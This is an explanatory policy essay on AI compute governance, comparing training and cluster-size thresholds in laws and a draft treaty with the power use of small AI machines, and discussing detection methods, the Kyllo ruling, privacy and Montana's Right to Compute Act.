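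The laws may also fail to cover important models. Moonshot AI's first Kimi K2, at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, falls below both the European and American thresholds. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models also fall outside the state laws' definition of a frontier model, if Jared Kaplan's figures for them include everything the laws count. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

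### Limits on the cluster itself

Other rules apply to an installation regardless of how its owner uses it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy performance, whether or not they are used for AI.

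The draft treaty would set a far lower limit, requiring any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s draw 11.2 kW at 700 W each. The two DGX H100 servers needed to hold them draw up to 20.4 kW in total, and an air conditioner to remove their heat would need about another 7 kW. The total of about 27 kW is within the 38 kW that a 200 A house service can carry continuously. Added to the example house's electric heating and car charger, it would overload the service, but it would just fit if the house had gas heating.

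*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this limit with those in two other proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts each limit to a number of H100s, based on their 16-bit speed, and then to power. Counting 8-bit operations instead would halve the power figures in the last four rows.

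| Limit | Rule | H100s | Power with H100 servers | Power with DGX B300 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | draft treaty, monitoring | 16 | 20 kW | 13 kW |
| 10¹⁷ operations per second | *A Narrow Path*, licence | 101 | 130 kW | 84 kW |
| 10¹⁸ | *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 1,011 | 1.3 MW | 0.84 MW |
| 10¹⁹ | *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10,111 | 13 MW | 8.4 MW |
| 10²⁰ | *Keep the Future Human*, ban; Executive Order 14110, reporting | 101,112 | 129 MW | 84 MW |

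As the last column shows, a fixed computing limit corresponds to less power as chips improve. A DGX B300 does about 18 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, equivalent to 18 H100s, and draws 15.1 kW. Each H100-equivalent therefore takes 0.83 kW instead of 1.3 kW, so every limit in the table corresponds to about a third less power than it did one chip generation earlier. If performance per watt rose another fourfold, 16 H100-equivalents would draw 3.3 kW, little more than a workstation with four 600 W cards.

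### A cluster that crosses the limit on one household circuit

The draft treaty also covers any cluster whose accelerators have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the cluster is much slower than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues added this condition to make it harder to train a large model across many small, unmonitored clusters. Small machines for running large models have a lot of memory for their speed, so the condition can have the odd effect of covering private owners whose clusters are fairly slow.

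| Machine | Wall draw | Speed in H100-equivalents | Accelerator memory | Covered by the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven DGX Sparks | 1.3 kW | under 2 | 1,408 GB | yes, because of memory |
| DGX Station | 1.7 kW | about 2.3 | 252 GB | no |
| Comino Grando, eight cards | 5.7 kW | about 4 | 768 GB | no |
| XFRA unit | 12.5 kW | about 8 | 1,536 GB | yes, because of memory |
| DGX B300 | 15.1 kW | about 18 | 2,100 GB | yes, on both counts |

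The treaty would cover eleven DGX Sparks, which fit on one 15 A circuit, but not a Comino that draws four times as much power. This assumes that the treaty's technical annex, which nobody has written, would count memory that the Spark's accelerator shares with its main processor. If it does, the smallest cluster that can hold Kimi K3, which takes thirteen Sparks, would need inspectors.

Span's plan would be hard to reconcile with such a treaty. Each XFRA unit would count as a separate covered cluster, and the draft bars governments from leaving chips in more places than inspectors can monitor.

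### Why the limit would have to keep falling

Improvements in algorithms, as well as hardware, weaken a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the arithmetic needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same abilities out of reach would require lowering the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to below 2 within two years and to about 0.6 after three. A single 600 W RTX PRO 6000 has roughly the speed of 0.6 H100-equivalents.

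The draft treaty restricts AI research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous without it. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

### What power and heat reveal about a site

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how well each detection method works for sites of different sizes, first assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, cooling equipment reveals the site in satellite images. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

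A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 100 kW installation fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, the kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. This is consistent with small sites looking like ordinary buildings, but four misses are weak evidence of the size at which detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better.

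Electricity records have similar limits. Steady power use through the day and night distinguishes a data centre from most offices and shops, which use much less at night, but not from aluminium smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with an estimated total capacity of about 10 GW. At 100 kW, ordinary businesses with refrigeration or equipment that runs all night can also draw steady power.

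Infrared images can show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day, which suggests that it contains working computers, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is running AI or something else, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with inspections of suspect sites.

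Sales records are a better guide to who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the sites of only 15 percent. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Scher and colleagues consider satellite images useless for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer, and for those they rely on mandatory reporting, sales records and inspections.

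### Car chargers, heat pumps and computers

No one can tell from a household's monthly electricity bill whether the power went to a computer or to common appliances. A DGX Station running at its full 1.7 kW uses 41 kWh a day, more than the 30 kWh an average American household uses. A 7.2 kW car charger uses 41 kWh in under six hours, and a heat pump that averages 1.7 kW on a cold day uses the same amount over that day.

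A smart meter shows more because it records consumption every hour or quarter of an hour. Car charging appears as a block of a few hours, and a heat pump's consumption follows the weather. A computer that works day and night adds a constant load, but so do a pond pump and a dehumidifier. A computer that answers occasional questions adds no regular pattern. An XFRA unit at full power would stand out on any bill, but the bill wouldn't show whether the load was an AI machine, a cryptocurrency miner or a heated greenhouse.

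Thermal cameras add little at this scale. They measure the temperature of outside surfaces, and heat from a computer warms a wall just as heat from any other appliance does. If an air conditioner removes the heat, the camera shows a warm outdoor unit like the neighbours'.

### *Kyllo v. United States*

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that American police also need a warrant before they point such a camera at a home. A federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps in a house in Florence, Oregon. Agents scanned the building from the street with a thermal imager and found that parts of it were unusually warm. A judge then issued a search warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills.

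The U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the scan was itself a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Justice Scalia's majority opinion applies when the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the warrant was valid without the scan. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the agents had only measured heat on the outside of the building, where anyone could have noticed it.

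A regulator still has some options under *Kyllo*. The decision protects homes, and the majority distinguished an earlier decision that had allowed aerial photography of a chemical plant, so a 100 MW site has much weaker protection. The decision's test may also protect less than it did in 2001, because anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

The decision didn't forbid the use of electricity bills. Detailed meter data has more protection in parts of the country. In a 2018 case about Naperville, Illinois, a federal appeals court ruled that a city-owned utility conducted a search when it recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. The court allowed this because the city was running an electricity grid rather than looking for crimes, but it warned that the answer might differ if police had easy access to the data. A programme that searched meter data for AI computers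 would be closer to the use the court warned about.

### Privacy and the burden on small owners

Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy among the main risks of governing hardware. To reduce these threats, they propose confining the rules to industrial-scale computing and developing monitoring that reveals as little as possible about what the chips are doing.

The draft treaty would require more of small owners. Governments would move clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into shared, monitored facilities, and the owners would use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. But it would remove the main reason to own the hardware for anyone who bought it to keep confidential data in their own building.

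Scher and colleagues also reply that few individuals would be affected, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. That was a good answer for the speed limit but is a weaker one for the memory limit, because eleven DGX Sparks exceed it and cost about $77,000. Dropping the memory condition would exempt these owners but would make it easier to combine many small clusters for a banned training run.

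The training thresholds are less restrictive for small owners. The law firm in the earlier example, which fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on its own documents, would use less than 0.05% of the 10²² operations at which monitoring begins.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to protect private computing from such rules altogether. Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act in April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that supports these laws, calls the act the first of its kind in the world. The legislature based the right on the state constitution's protections for property and free expression (Montana Code Annotated, *Legislative findings*, 2025).

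Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) allows restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes only if they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to a law. The section makes no distinction between a laptop and a data centre, but a rule about 100 MW sites would probably pass the test more easily than a register of every workstation, because the state would have to justify including every workstation. The act binds only Montana's state and local authorities, and a valid federal law, including one that carried out a treaty, would override it.

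### Whether rules for large sites are enough

The case for regulating only large sites is strong if the aim is to oversee frontier training. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes 9 MW even on efficient hardware, which is close to the size at which satellite images can reliably identify a site. A threshold of around 1 MW would cover every such run at a single site and exempt every household machine, but regulators would need sales records and mandatory reporting to find sites near that threshold.

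Such a limit would do nothing about a person who misuses one copy of a downloaded model, and a much lower limit would hardly do better, because the Comino can hold all of Kimi K2.5 and still falls below the strictest limit anyone has proposed. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous models need little computing power and call for other kinds of rules for them. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would not be enough if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Governments would then have to control the model's use as well as its training, by more invasive means than the treaty contains.

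The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A lower training threshold could bring the developers of those models under the rules before they publish the weights, without requiring home inspections.
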